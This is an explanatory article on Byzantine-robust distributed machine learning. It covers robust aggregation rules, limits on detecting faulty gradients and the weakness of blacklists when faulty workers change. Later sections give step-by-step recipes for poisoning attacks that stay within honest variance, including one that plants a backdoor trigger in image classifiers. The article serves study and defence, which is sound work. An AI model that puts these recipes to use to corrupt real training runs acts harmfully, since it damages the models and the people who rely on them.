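# Faulty gradients that look honest, and why blacklists fail when the faulty workers change

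## How many machines train one model, and what a faulty one can do

Distributed training splits the work of fitting one machine-learning model across many computers. Large models need it because a single machine would take far too long, and projects whose data sit on thousands of separate phones need it too. The more machines take part, the more likely it is that some are broken or controlled by a stranger. Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how training can succeed even when some machines return wrong results.

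### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

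In the standard set-up, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe, one machine (the server) holds the parameters and n others (the workers) compute gradients. Each round has the same steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers.
2. Each worker i draws a random sample of the training data, computes the gradient gᵢ on that sample and returns it.
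3. The server averages the n gradients and moves the parameters: new x = x − η · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Training is synchronous, so the server takes no step until the round is complete. If a worker sends nothing, the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model treats its gradient as a zero vector and continues. A full run repeats this for T rounds, often many thousands.

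Each worker computes a gradient on a random sample of the data. The result is a stochastic gradient, which equals the true gradient, computed on all the data, plus noise that averages out to zero only over many draws. Honest workers therefore return different vectors in every round, and the server doesn't have the true gradient to compare them with.

We need a few definitions to describe that disagreement. The mean of several gradients is their entry-by-entry average. The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines the variance of a random vector as the expected squared norm of the difference between the vector and its mean. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance.

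The statistical reason to average gradients is that averaging n independent honest ones divides the variance by n, so the average over a hundred workers has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single gradient. The norm of the noise combines the errors in every entry, so it grows with the number of parameters. A typical error of 0.01 in each of a million entries gives a noise vector of norm 10. Two honest gradients can therefore be far apart even when no single entry of either looks odd.

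### What one wrong gradient does to an average

Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter. Four honest workers return gradients of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, whose average is 1.1. If whoever controls the fifth worker wants the average of all five to be −5, that worker has to send 5 × (−5) − 4.4 = −29.4. The server then moves the parameter in the wrong direction, more than four times as far as the honest average would have moved it.

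Adding honest workers does not prevent this. With 999 of them averaging 1.1, one faulty worker can produce the same result by sending about −6,099. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that if the server combines the gradients with any fixed non-zero weights, a single faulty worker can make the result equal any vector. The server could give that worker a weight of zero, but, as they note, it would first need a way to find out which worker is faulty.

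The arithmetic above assumes that the fifth worker knows the other four numbers, a generous assumption that researchers deliberately make. In a Byzantine fault, the faulty machine can send anything. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the term through a story about generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. In the machine learning version, the server is honest, but faulty workers may know its rule, read the honest gradients before choosing their own, and coordinate with one another.

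Researchers also assume that δ, the share of workers that are faulty, is below one half. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) treats this limit as obvious. It is needed because, if half of the workers consistently return gradients for one loss and the other half for a different loss, no one can tell from the messages which half is honest.

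The definition of a Byzantine worker does not depend on motive. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels among the causes, along with coordinated attacks. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) likewise counts a worker as Byzantine whether an accident or an attack spoiled its gradient. This broad definition helps designers, because a method that withstands every possible message also withstands whatever a damaged chip sends. But it makes negative results harder to interpret. A damaged chip does not use other workers' gradients to work out the most harmful reply, so a proof that some attack must succeed is weaker evidence about broken hardware than about a hostile participant.

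### Four replacements for the average

Any weighted average fails, so the usual defence is a robust aggregation rule, a different way for the server to turn n gradients into one. Four such rules recur in the literature.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values separately for each entry of the gradient. In the example, the sorted values are −29.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the faulty worker had sent minus one billion instead of −29.4.

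The trimmed mean also treats each entry separately. It discards a set number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value from each end leaves 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1, which average about 0.97.

The geometric median of a set of gradients is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use it for training on phones and similar devices, and cite a classical bound on its error. If a quarter of the gradients are corrupt, the geometric median is at most three times as far from the true value as the most distant honest gradient is. If two fifths are corrupt, the factor is six, and it grows without limit as the corrupt share approaches one half.

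Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one worker's gradient and discards the rest. For f faulty workers out of n, it scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, each gradient has two such neighbours, and Krum selects 1.0, which scores 0.05, while −29.4 scores over 1,800. Krum counts only the nearest neighbours to guard against collusion. If it counted the distance to every gradient, one faulty worker could send a vector remote enough to shift the centre of the whole set, and a second could send a vector at the new centre and have it selected.

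Many practitioners now prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring gradients. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove that it is robust, years after people began relying on it.

In the definition that Bareilles and colleagues refine, an aggregation rule is robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest average stays below a constant times the variance of the honest gradients. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes most leading rules in similar terms, with an error no larger than the largest deviation among honest messages. The guarantee therefore allows more error when honest gradients differ more, which leaves room for wrong gradients that no single round exposes. Krum's original guarantee also requires the true gradient to be large relative to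 the noise. With 20 workers, 4 of them faulty, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires it to be about nine and a half times as long as the typical noise. Gradients shrink towards zero as training nears a minimum, so this condition must fail at some point in a successful run.

These rules can also do harm when every worker is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give an example of lopsided noise with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Adding workers does not reduce the error of a server that takes medians of this noise. Their more practical example is a set of handwritten digits in which half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from the two most common classes clustered together, the median rules and Krum kept choosing from that cluster, and the model learned those two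 classes and ignored the other eight. The workers that drew rare digits were honest and had the most informative gradients, but those gradients were outliers.

All four rules assume that a bad gradient lies far from the good ones. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) wrote that every attack and defence they knew of shared this assumption, since each supposed that real damage requires a large change to at least some parameters. They argued that this is false. Yin and colleagues had already warned that faulty machines sending only moderate values are hard to detect and can still significantly reduce performance. The assumption also fails in the opposite way with the digits, where the distant gradients were good ones.

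### Bad gradients and bad workers

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) sorts earlier ways of defending a server into two groups. Some filter out corrupted gradients without trying to identify the workers that sent them, while others detect corrupted workers and ignore what they send afterwards.

The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum are all filters. They are memoryless, meaning that they use only the current round's gradients and keep no record of which worker sent what in earlier rounds. Krum does select a particular worker each round, but its choice does not affect the next round.

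Whether a worker is faulty and whether its gradient should be discarded are separate questions. An honest worker with an unlucky sample can return a gradient that the server should discard, but expelling the worker for it would be a mistake. A faulty worker can also send gradients that do no damage. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on ten workers, four of them faulty. In one test, the faulty workers computed their gradients from deliberately wrong labels. The detection method, SafeguardSGD, caught none of the four, but the model still reached about 92% accuracy, as good as training on the honest workers alone.

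A server that uses blacklisting excludes a worker from later rounds because of its past behaviour. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) describes an early scheme, in which the server keeps a running average of each worker's gradients and permanently removes any worker whose average strays too far. The basic form of SafeguardSGD also removes workers permanently. Milder schemes keep a reputation score for each worker and give the doubtful ones less weight. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk". If the server removes an honest worker by mistake, training loses that worker's computing power and perhaps data that no other worker has.

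Blacklisting also assumes that a worker's past behavior helps predict its future behavior. Most of the theory takes this as given. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy* assumes that the same workers are faulty throughout training and that the server does not know at the start which ones they are. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also assume a fixed set of faulty workers, following the standard convention in distributed computing. They note that memoryless rules don't need this assumption, only a limit on the number of faulty workers in each round.

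Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, define the static and dynamic settings using 𝒢ₜ, the set of honest workers in round t. This set is the same in every round in the static setting but can change in the dynamic setting, and any such change counts as switching. A worker that is faulty in one round may therefore be honest in the next.

There are ordinary reasons to expect the set of faulty machines to change during training. Dorfman and colleagues point to phones that join and leave, software updates that open or close a security hole, volunteers' machines that fail now and then, and attackers who behave well for a while to escape detection. Karimireddy and colleagues defend the assumption that the set is fixed by arguing that a system can register its participants in advance, which stops one machine from posing as another. But registration doesn't prevent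 a registered machine from computing correctly at some times and wrongly at others, as some defective chips do.

Blacklisting assumes that the same workers stay faulty. Suppose two of ten workers are faulty in each round. If they are always workers 3 and 7, a blacklist that catches them leaves eight honest workers to finish the training. If a different pair is faulty each round, with no worker repeated, a blacklist that catches every faulty worker will have removed all ten by the end of the fifth round, even though no more than two were faulty at once.

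## Why one round cannot always reveal a wrong gradient

A server can only blacklist a worker after noticing something wrong. Sometimes one round is enough to reveal the fault, as with the −29.4 among four values near 1. But Karimireddy and colleagues proved that in some rounds no rule can separate faulty gradients from honest ones, because the server would receive the same numbers with or without a fault.

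### Two explanations for the same numbers

The proof needs only one number per worker. Suppose up to 10 of 100 workers may be faulty, so δ = 0.1. Let ρ² = 1 be an upper bound on the average squared distance between two honest workers' values.

In the honest world, no worker is faulty, and each independently sends ρ/√δ ≈ 3.16 with probability δ/2 = 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The average squared distance between two workers is 0.95, which is within the limit. The true mean is 0.05 × 3.16 ≈ 0.158.

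In the faulty world, every honest worker sends 0, so the true mean is 0. The faulty workers imitate the honest world by randomly drawing the number of large values it would have produced. That many of them send 3.16, and the rest send 0.

The imitation fails only if the draw requires more than ten large values. The average is five, and by Markov's inequality a nonnegative quantity reaches twice its average at most half the time, so the imitation succeeds at least half the time. With 100 workers, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

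Suppose the server now receives 95 zeros and five values of 3.16. If it answers 0.158, it is right in the honest world and wrong by 0.158 in the faulty one. If it answers 0, the reverse holds, and an answer halfway between is wrong by 0.079 in both. Knowing which worker sent which number doesn't help, since any five workers could have drawn the rare value in a single round. Adding workers doesn't help either, because with 10,000 of them the server would receive about 500 large values in either world.

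The squared gap between the two means is (ρ√δ/2)² = δρ²/4, or 0.025 here. Karimireddy and colleagues state their theorem as δρ², but their proof yields only δρ²/4. The halfway answer lowers the constant further. The result is useful because it shows that the unavoidable squared error grows in proportion to both the faulty share and the squared spread.

The value 3.16 is a clear outlier in both worlds. The server can detect that the gradients from five workers differ from those of the other 95, but it can't tell whether those five workers are faulty or have drawn rare and informative data, like the workers with the rare digits.

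The two worlds also show why a gradient can pass every statistical test and still do harm. Every statistic the server could compute from the submitted numbers is the same in both worlds, yet their average is a good estimate in one and a biased one in the other. The harm depends on what an honest worker would have sent, which the server doesn't know. Tests on a single vector are even weaker. If the true gradient is (4, 0, −4, 0), a faulty worker can send (−4, 0, 4, 0). This vector has the same norm, and its entries have the same mean and variance, but it points in the opposite direction. A server that compared directions would catch this when the noise is small, but it wouldn't catch a faulty worker that copies a real gradient. In the earlier example with honest values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, a fifth worker can copy the 0.8 and lower the average from 1.1 to 1.04.

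### How much error a good rule leaves

The limit matters more because a known rule matches it up to a constant factor. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if its expected squared error, measured from the honest average, is at most c·δ·ρ² for some constant c, which has the same form as the lower limit. They proved that their rule, centred clipping, meets this definition. It starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, moves any gradient that lies too far from the guess closer to it, and averages the results. The constant in their proof is 4,000, for faulty shares up to a tenth, and they did not try to reduce it.

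More recent work has much better constants. Bareilles and colleagues compare rules by a robustness coefficient, the smallest multiple of the honest variance that satisfies their definition of robustness. With f faulty workers out of n, no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, come close to this with a relative of centred clipping, based on an older statistical method called the Huber estimator. For 100 workers, 10 of them faulty, the formulas in the two papers give these values:

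| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Huber-type rule of Gaucher and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.29 |
| MultiKrum, averaging the 90 best gradients | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Geometric median | 0.125 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

Krum's coefficient stays near 1 even if only one worker in 100 is faulty, because Krum returns a single worker's gradient with all of its noise.

When all honest workers sample from the same data, ρ² is at most 2σ², where σ is the usual noise level (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023, *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*). A robust rule's squared error is then at most 2cδσ², and faulty workers can cause a bias of the order of σ√δ.

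The possible bias grows with the square root of δ because a share δ of the workers can send values about σ/√δ from the mean without giving the whole set an implausible variance. These values shift the average by about δ × σ/√δ = σ√δ, so reducing the faulty share from 10% to 0.1% reduces the possible bias only tenfold. If honest gradients never had a norm above some known ρ, the server could shorten any longer gradient to that length, and the faulty ones could then move the average by at most about δρ. The proof uses rare large honest values, which rule out such a limit.

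### What a small bias does over a whole run

A bias of 0.158 can do lasting damage if it persists, because it does not cancel over many rounds. Much larger random noise does little lasting damage, because it points in different directions in different rounds and mostly cancels.

Dorfman and colleagues give a bound that separates the two effects. Let bₜ be the bias of the server's combined gradient in round t, V² the average variance of that combined gradient, and Δ₁ the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move, and the learning rate η must be at most 1/L. In one round, the expected loss then falls by at least

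(η/2) · (‖true gradient‖² − ‖bₜ‖²) − (η²L/2) · (variance in that round).

The total fall over T rounds can't exceed Δ₁. Adding up the rounds and rearranging gives

average of ‖true gradient‖² ≤ 2Δ₁/(ηT) + ηLV² + average of ‖bₜ‖².

More rounds shrink the term with Δ₁, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the term with V², but neither affects the bias term. This is because the one-round formula guarantees progress only while the true gradient is longer than the bias.

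A small example reaches this limit exactly. Take one parameter x with loss x²/2, whose true gradient is x, and suppose that a bias of −0.158 enters every round. The server receives x − 0.158, so it stops moving at x = 0.158, where the squared gradient is 0.025, and longer training does not help. A flatter loss makes the outcome worse. With loss 0.01 · x²/2, the server stops at x = 15.8, where the loss is 1.25 above the minimum instead of 0.0125.

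How much the limit matters for machines that are broken rather than malicious depends on whether their errors average out. Errors that point in a new direction each round and average to zero add to the variance, and a smaller learning rate reduces their effect. But a chip that always makes the same mistake adds to the bias, as an attacker would.

### Small shifts in many entries

The proof uses a single number, but models have millions of parameters, so faulty workers can make a large total shift while changing each entry only slightly. In the earlier example, the gradient has a million entries, each with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Late in training, the true gradient might be only 0.0005 in each entry, for a norm of 0.5. If faulty workers shift each entry of the server's result by 0.001 against the true gradient, the result points in exactly the opposite direction and the server moves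 uphill. The shift in each entry is only a tenth of the standard deviation, but the whole shift has a norm of 1, twice that of the true gradient.

A robust rule doesn't necessarily prevent such a shift. If the noise is normally distributed and 10 of 100 workers send very low values for an entry, the coordinate-wise median for that entry moves down by about 0.14 standard deviations. The rule keeps the error in each entry small, but the errors still add up across a million entries.

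*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies a better rule for this problem, which measures how widely the gradients vary along each direction, including directions that combine many entries. For every subset of n − f gradients, the rule finds the direction in which the subset varies most. It then averages the subset for which this largest variation is smallest. A shift that several workers share tends to create an unusually large variation along one direction, even if it is invisible in any single entry.

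The gain can be large. With 100 honest workers and the noise above, the total spread has a norm of about 10, while the spread along the worst single direction is about 0.01 × (1 + √(1,000,000/100)) ≈ 1. But if 10 of 100 workers are faulty, there are about 17 trillion subsets to compare. Boudou and colleagues used only seven workers in their experiments because the method takes so much computation, though they mention a variant that takes less. According to Gaucher and colleagues, some rules have an error that doesn't grow with dimension. No rule can avoid the δρ² limit, which applies even when the gradient is a single number.

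### Less noise, at a price

The possible harm scales with the noise in honest gradients, so reducing that noise reduces the possible harm. If a worker averages the gradients of a batch of B data samples, it divides its variance by B and therefore the possible bias by √B.

Dorfman and colleagues conclude that the batch size B must grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds. For a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, their bound contains the length of the bias instead of its square. Without faults, the error falls like 1/√T. The bias is proportional to σ√δ/√B, so it shrinks as fast only if B grows in proportion to T. Each worker then computes about T² sample gradients in total. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 million, compared with 10,000 at one sample per round.

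This figure may be too pessimistic for neural networks, which aren't convex. The non-convex bound contains the squared bias, so by the same arithmetic a batch of order √T would reduce that term to 1/√T. That still means 100 samples per round instead of one.

The total amount of computation is often fixed, so larger batches mean fewer rounds. Yang and colleagues worked out the batch size that minimises a theoretical bound on the error under this constraint. It grows with the share of faulty workers and with the cube root of the total computation. When there are many workers, doubling the faulty share from 10% to 20% raises the best batch size by about 65%, while eight times the computation only doubles it. In their experiments, more faulty workers also called for larger batches. Large batches reduced accuracy even without an attack, however, so they scaled every update to a fixed length to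 counter this.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, checked whether ordinary batches are large enough for the guarantees of two rules to apply. Like Krum's original guarantee, both require the noise to be small relative to the gradient. They measured the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 rounds of training an image classifier. MultiKrum's condition failed even with 256 samples per worker, the largest batch they tried. The condition for minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the n − f gradients that lie closest together, held at 32 samples with one faulty worker but failed at 256 with five.

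A failed condition removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that an attack will work. In this case, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did work. When 8 of 20 workers used it, accuracy under minimum-diameter averaging fell from 67% to about 40%. Larger batches reduced the damage. The measurements may make the rules look better than they are, since they cover only the start of training, before the gradients have shrunk.

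Variance reduction lowers the noise without larger batches. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) combines the geometric median with SAGA, an existing variance-reduction technique. Each worker stores the most recent gradient it computed for each of its data samples. When it draws a sample, it computes the new gradient, subtracts the stored one for that sample, and adds the average of all its stored gradients. If the parameters have barely moved since the worker last drew that sample, the new and old gradients nearly cancel, and the worker sends something close to the gradient on all its data.

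The method needs a lot of memory. With a million parameters and 10,000 samples, a worker has to store ten billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and large models have many thousands of times more parameters. The method also needs a fixed set of samples that the worker revisits.

Honest workers that hold different data can compute different gradients even without sampling noise. Wu and colleagues' bound on the geometric median's squared error has one part for noise within each worker and another for differences between workers' data. With 10% of workers faulty, the bound multiplies both parts by about 5. Variance reduction shrinks only the noise part. Gaucher and colleagues study workers that compute exact gradients on their own data. For the losses they study, the error falls quickly at first and then stops at a floor proportional to the squared differences between honest gradients.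 They show that this floor is the lowest possible, up to a constant. So when phones hold different users' data, faulty phones can still cause error even if every honest phone computes its gradient exactly.

Some systems use local differential privacy, in which each honest worker adds random noise to its gradient before sending it, so that the server can't learn much about any single data sample. To keep the same level of privacy over T rounds, the noise has to grow with √T. This noise widens the spread of the honest gradients, and Boudou and colleagues proved that faulty workers can exploit that. In their attack, the faulty workers try to work out whether a particular sample is in an honest worker's data, then send gradients that depend on the answer and that the server's rule will accept. The rule limits the harm to roughly the spread of the honest gradients, so a wider spread allows more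 harm.

Boudou and colleagues measured generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. In experiments with seven workers, one of them faulty, the gap first grew as the noise increased and then shrank. Very strong noise prevents the attacker from working out whether the sample is present, so the first step of the attack fails. But strong noise also makes it harder to fit the training data, so this result isn't a reason to add as much noise as possible. They add that practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where more noise widens the gap.

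## Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

The proof of the δρ² limit relies on an artificial case in which honest workers occasionally send a large value, but attacks on real training runs have to work with ordinary noisy gradients. Most of the attacks below are within-variance attacks, whose faulty gradients stay inside the natural spread of the honest ones by at least one measure, and they differ mainly in which measure that is.

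### One large error among a million entries

Krum and the geometric median judge a gradient by its distance from the others, which combines the differences in all entries into one number. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that the same distance can come from small differences in every entry or a huge difference in just one.

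In this attack, the attacker averages the honest gradients, adds a number γ to one entry of the average, and finds the largest γ at which the server's rule still selects the result. Every faulty worker then sends that vector.

In the earlier example with a million entries, an honest gradient is about 10 away from the true gradient, and two honest gradients are about 14 apart because both are noisy. The attacker's vector has almost no noise, since averaging removes most of it, so it can have an error of 10 in one entry and still be only about 14 away from each honest gradient. That error is a thousand times the usual noise in the entry, and the possible error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Krum allows an even larger error, because identical faulty gradients are neighbours at distance zero.

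El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 27 of 57 workers faulty. The attack lasted 50 rounds, but under Krum and a variant of the geometric median, the model had still not recovered 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 18 of 39 workers were faulty. Accuracy under Krum was 33% lower after 1,000 rounds, and the geometric median variant produced no useful model. With 9 of 39 workers faulty on MNIST, both rules failed at a learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, though the lower rate slowed training.

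El Mhamdi and colleagues designed a rule called Bulyan to stop this attack. With f faulty workers out of n, Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to collect n − 2f gradients. For each entry, it then averages the n − 4f collected values closest to their median. This second step discards a value that is off by 10 in an entry whose honest values vary by 0.01. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers. With 9 of 39 workers faulty, it did as well as averaging only the honest gradients.

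Bulyan's error in each entry is also provably at most on the order of σ/√d, where d is the number of parameters. In the example, this is 10/1,000 = 0.01, the same as the honest noise in one entry. If every entry has an error of that size, the total error is again 10.

### A small shift in every entry

*A Little Is Enough* uses exactly this remaining room. The attacker doesn't need to see the honest workers' messages, only the data on the workers it controls. In the original version, workers send updated parameters instead of gradients, but the steps are the same:

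1. The corrupted workers compute what they would honestly send.
2. For each entry j, the attacker calculates the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of those values.
3. The attacker works out how many honest workers it needs on its side to have a majority. With f corrupted workers out of n, this is s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
4. It looks up the number z for which a share (n − s)/n of a normal distribution lies below z standard deviations.
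5. Every corrupted worker sends μⱼ + zσⱼ in every entry.

In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupted. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers. The other 48 workers make up 48/50 = 0.96 of the total, which gives z = 1.75. If two honest workers happen to have values above μⱼ + 1.75σⱼ in some entry, then 26 of the 50 values are at or above the corrupted value, and the median equals the corrupted value.

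The formula slightly overestimates z because it counts all 50 workers, although only 26 are honest. On average, only about one of the 26 lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations. To expect two, the attacker would have to reduce z to about 1.43. This makes little difference to the attack, because when too few honest values lie further out, the median falls on or next to the largest honest values, which are also far from the mean.

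The trimmed mean fails for the same reason as the median. With 24 of 50 workers corrupted, it discards 24 values from each end. If at least two honest values lie further out than the corrupted ones, both remaining values are corrupted. Baruch and colleagues tested a version that averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. The corrupted values pull the median towards themselves, so this version keeps them and discards honest values on the opposite side.

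Krum fails because the shifted mean has so little noise. In the million-entry example, a shift of one standard deviation in every entry has a norm of 10, so a corrupted gradient is about 14 away from each honest one, as far as honest gradients are from each other. But the corrupted gradients are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With ten of 51 workers corrupted, Krum scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. An honest gradient scores about 7,800 and a corrupted one about 6,000, so Krum selects a corrupted one. If the shift is smaller than one standard deviation, Krum can select even a single corrupted gradient, because it is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another.

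Bulyan combines the two weaknesses. Its first step uses Krum, which selects the corrupted gradients over honest ones. Its second step then works with a smaller set, in which the corrupted gradients are 10 of 31 instead of 10 of 51.

Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, 20% of them corrupted, and a shift of one standard deviation. Their network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The middle column below shows how far ten corrupted workers would move each rule's result if honest values were normally distributed and Bulyan's first step selected all ten.

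| Server's rule | Calculated shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | about 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | about 20% |

The plain average did best because it gives the corrupted workers only their one-fifth share of the weight. The other rules give them more, and the rules with larger calculated shifts had lower accuracy. Krum lost a third of its accuracy with just 5% of workers corrupted. The plain average is still unsafe because a single enormous gradient ruins it. Baruch and colleagues note that an attacker could have one worker send such a gradient while the others make small shifts.

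On MNIST, the researchers used 12 corrupted workers out of 51 and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Every rule lost accuracy, with Krum again the worst and the plain average barely affected. When all the workers shifted their values by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST, the easier task. The researchers attribute the difference to workers agreeing more closely on an easy task, which leaves less spread to exploit. In the abstract of the published version, they state that the attack needs high enough variance between workers.

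The attacker can also use the room within the honest spread to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the finished model give an answer the attacker chose. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of an image. The corrupted workers trained a model to respond to the square, then limited each parameter's change to 0.2 standard deviations. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, the CIFAR-10 models protected by the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan gave the attacker's answer for 81% to 95% of images with the square. Their accuracy on normal images was 52% to 56%, which might not seem suspicious to someone who didn't know that 59.6% was possible. On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost every time and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

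### Reversing the direction

A small training step lowers the loss only if the server's result points within 90 degrees of the true gradient, which means their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) must be positive. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, designed attacks to make it negative. Each faulty worker sends −ε times the average of the honest gradients, where ε is positive.

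If f of n workers are faulty and each sends −ε times the honest average, the plain average of all n gradients is (n − f − εf)/n times the honest average. It reverses direction only if ε is greater than (n − f)/f. With 5 of 25 workers faulty, ε has to exceed 4, while ε = 0.1 only shortens the result to 78% of the honest average.

A small ε is more dangerous for Krum. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three faulty workers send −0.1. The honest average is about 0.22. For each value, Krum adds up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the value with the lowest sum. The sum is 0.0244 for −0.1 and 0.0304 for 0, the best honest value, so Krum selects −0.1 and training moves the wrong way.

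Xie and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the honest gradients are close enough together, almost half the workers are faulty, and there are more than 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2 honest workers, which is 884 for ε = 0.1. In practice, far fewer honest workers were enough. On CIFAR-10, with 14 honest workers and 11 faulty ones, Krum failed at ε = 0.1 and even at ε = 1. It resisted the attack at ε = 10 because the faulty gradients were then too far from the honest ones.

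Attacking the median needs a different version, with large faulty values. If honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two faulty workers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. These faulty values are obvious outliers, so this isn't a within-variance attack. But the median is still a value that an honest worker sent, so checking only the server's output would reveal nothing odd.

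Xie and colleagues give a condition for reversing the median when just over half of the workers are honest. The true gradient in each entry must be smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is the noise in that entry. With 12 of 25 workers faulty, this limit is 0.29σ. The inequality behind the condition doesn't hold for every kind of noise. If honest values are zero apart from rare large positive ones, the smallest is never negative, and the attacker can't make the median negative. But for normally distributed noise, the attack works on much larger gradients than the condition covers. The smallest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67σ below the true gradient, so any gradient smaller than 1.67σ is vulnerable. Gradients shrink during successful training, so most runs eventually become vulnerable.

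In these experiments, the faulty gradients replaced those of a set of workers chosen at random each round, so a blacklist would have had no fixed group to exclude.

### Staying within the honest distances

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, let the honest gradients themselves determine how large a faulty one can be. The attacker starts from the honest average and moves away from it in a chosen direction, for example directly against the average. It goes as far as one of two limits allows:

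- In the Min-Max attack, the faulty gradient's largest distance to any honest gradient can't exceed the largest distance between two honest gradients.
- In the Min-Sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to the honest gradients can't exceed the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

With the honest values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, the largest distance between two values is 0.7. Min-Max therefore allows a faulty value as low as 0.8, which is 0.7 below the highest honest value. The honest value 1.5 has the largest sum of squared distances to the other honest values, 0.90. Min-Sum therefore allows a faulty value as low as 0.7, whose squared distances to the honest values also sum to 0.90.

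The limits are much looser in high dimensions. In the million-entry example, honest gradients are about 14 apart, and a noise-free vector can move about 10 from the average before it is as far from the honest gradients as they are from each other. If 10 of 100 workers send a gradient shifted by 10 in the direction opposite to the true gradient, they move the plain average by 1, which is enough to reverse the late-training gradient of norm 0.5. *A Little Is Enough* allows shifts of about the same length but pushes every entry upwards, whichever way the gradient points, so its shifts do less harm than ones aimed against the gradient.

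Neither limit depends on the server's rule, so the attacker doesn't need to know that rule. The attacker must still know the honest gradients or estimate them from its own workers' data.

### Copying an honest worker

If workers hold different data, faulty workers can do harm without inventing a gradient. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi introduced in 2022, all the faulty workers copy the messages of the same honest worker throughout training.

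Suppose 5 of 25 workers are faulty and copy worker 1. Worker 1's gradient then has 6/25 = 24% of the weight in a plain average, compared with 4% for each of the other honest workers. If worker 1 has only pictures of cats, cats are overrepresented in training. Krum can do worse, because worker 1 and its copies each have five neighbours at distance zero. If Krum selects that gradient every round, the model trains on worker 1's data alone.

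The attacker can do more harm by copying a worker whose gradients are unusual. The choice of worker matters much less if all the workers sample from the same data, because a copied gradient is then still correct on average. The copies then mainly add noise by reducing the number of independent gradients.

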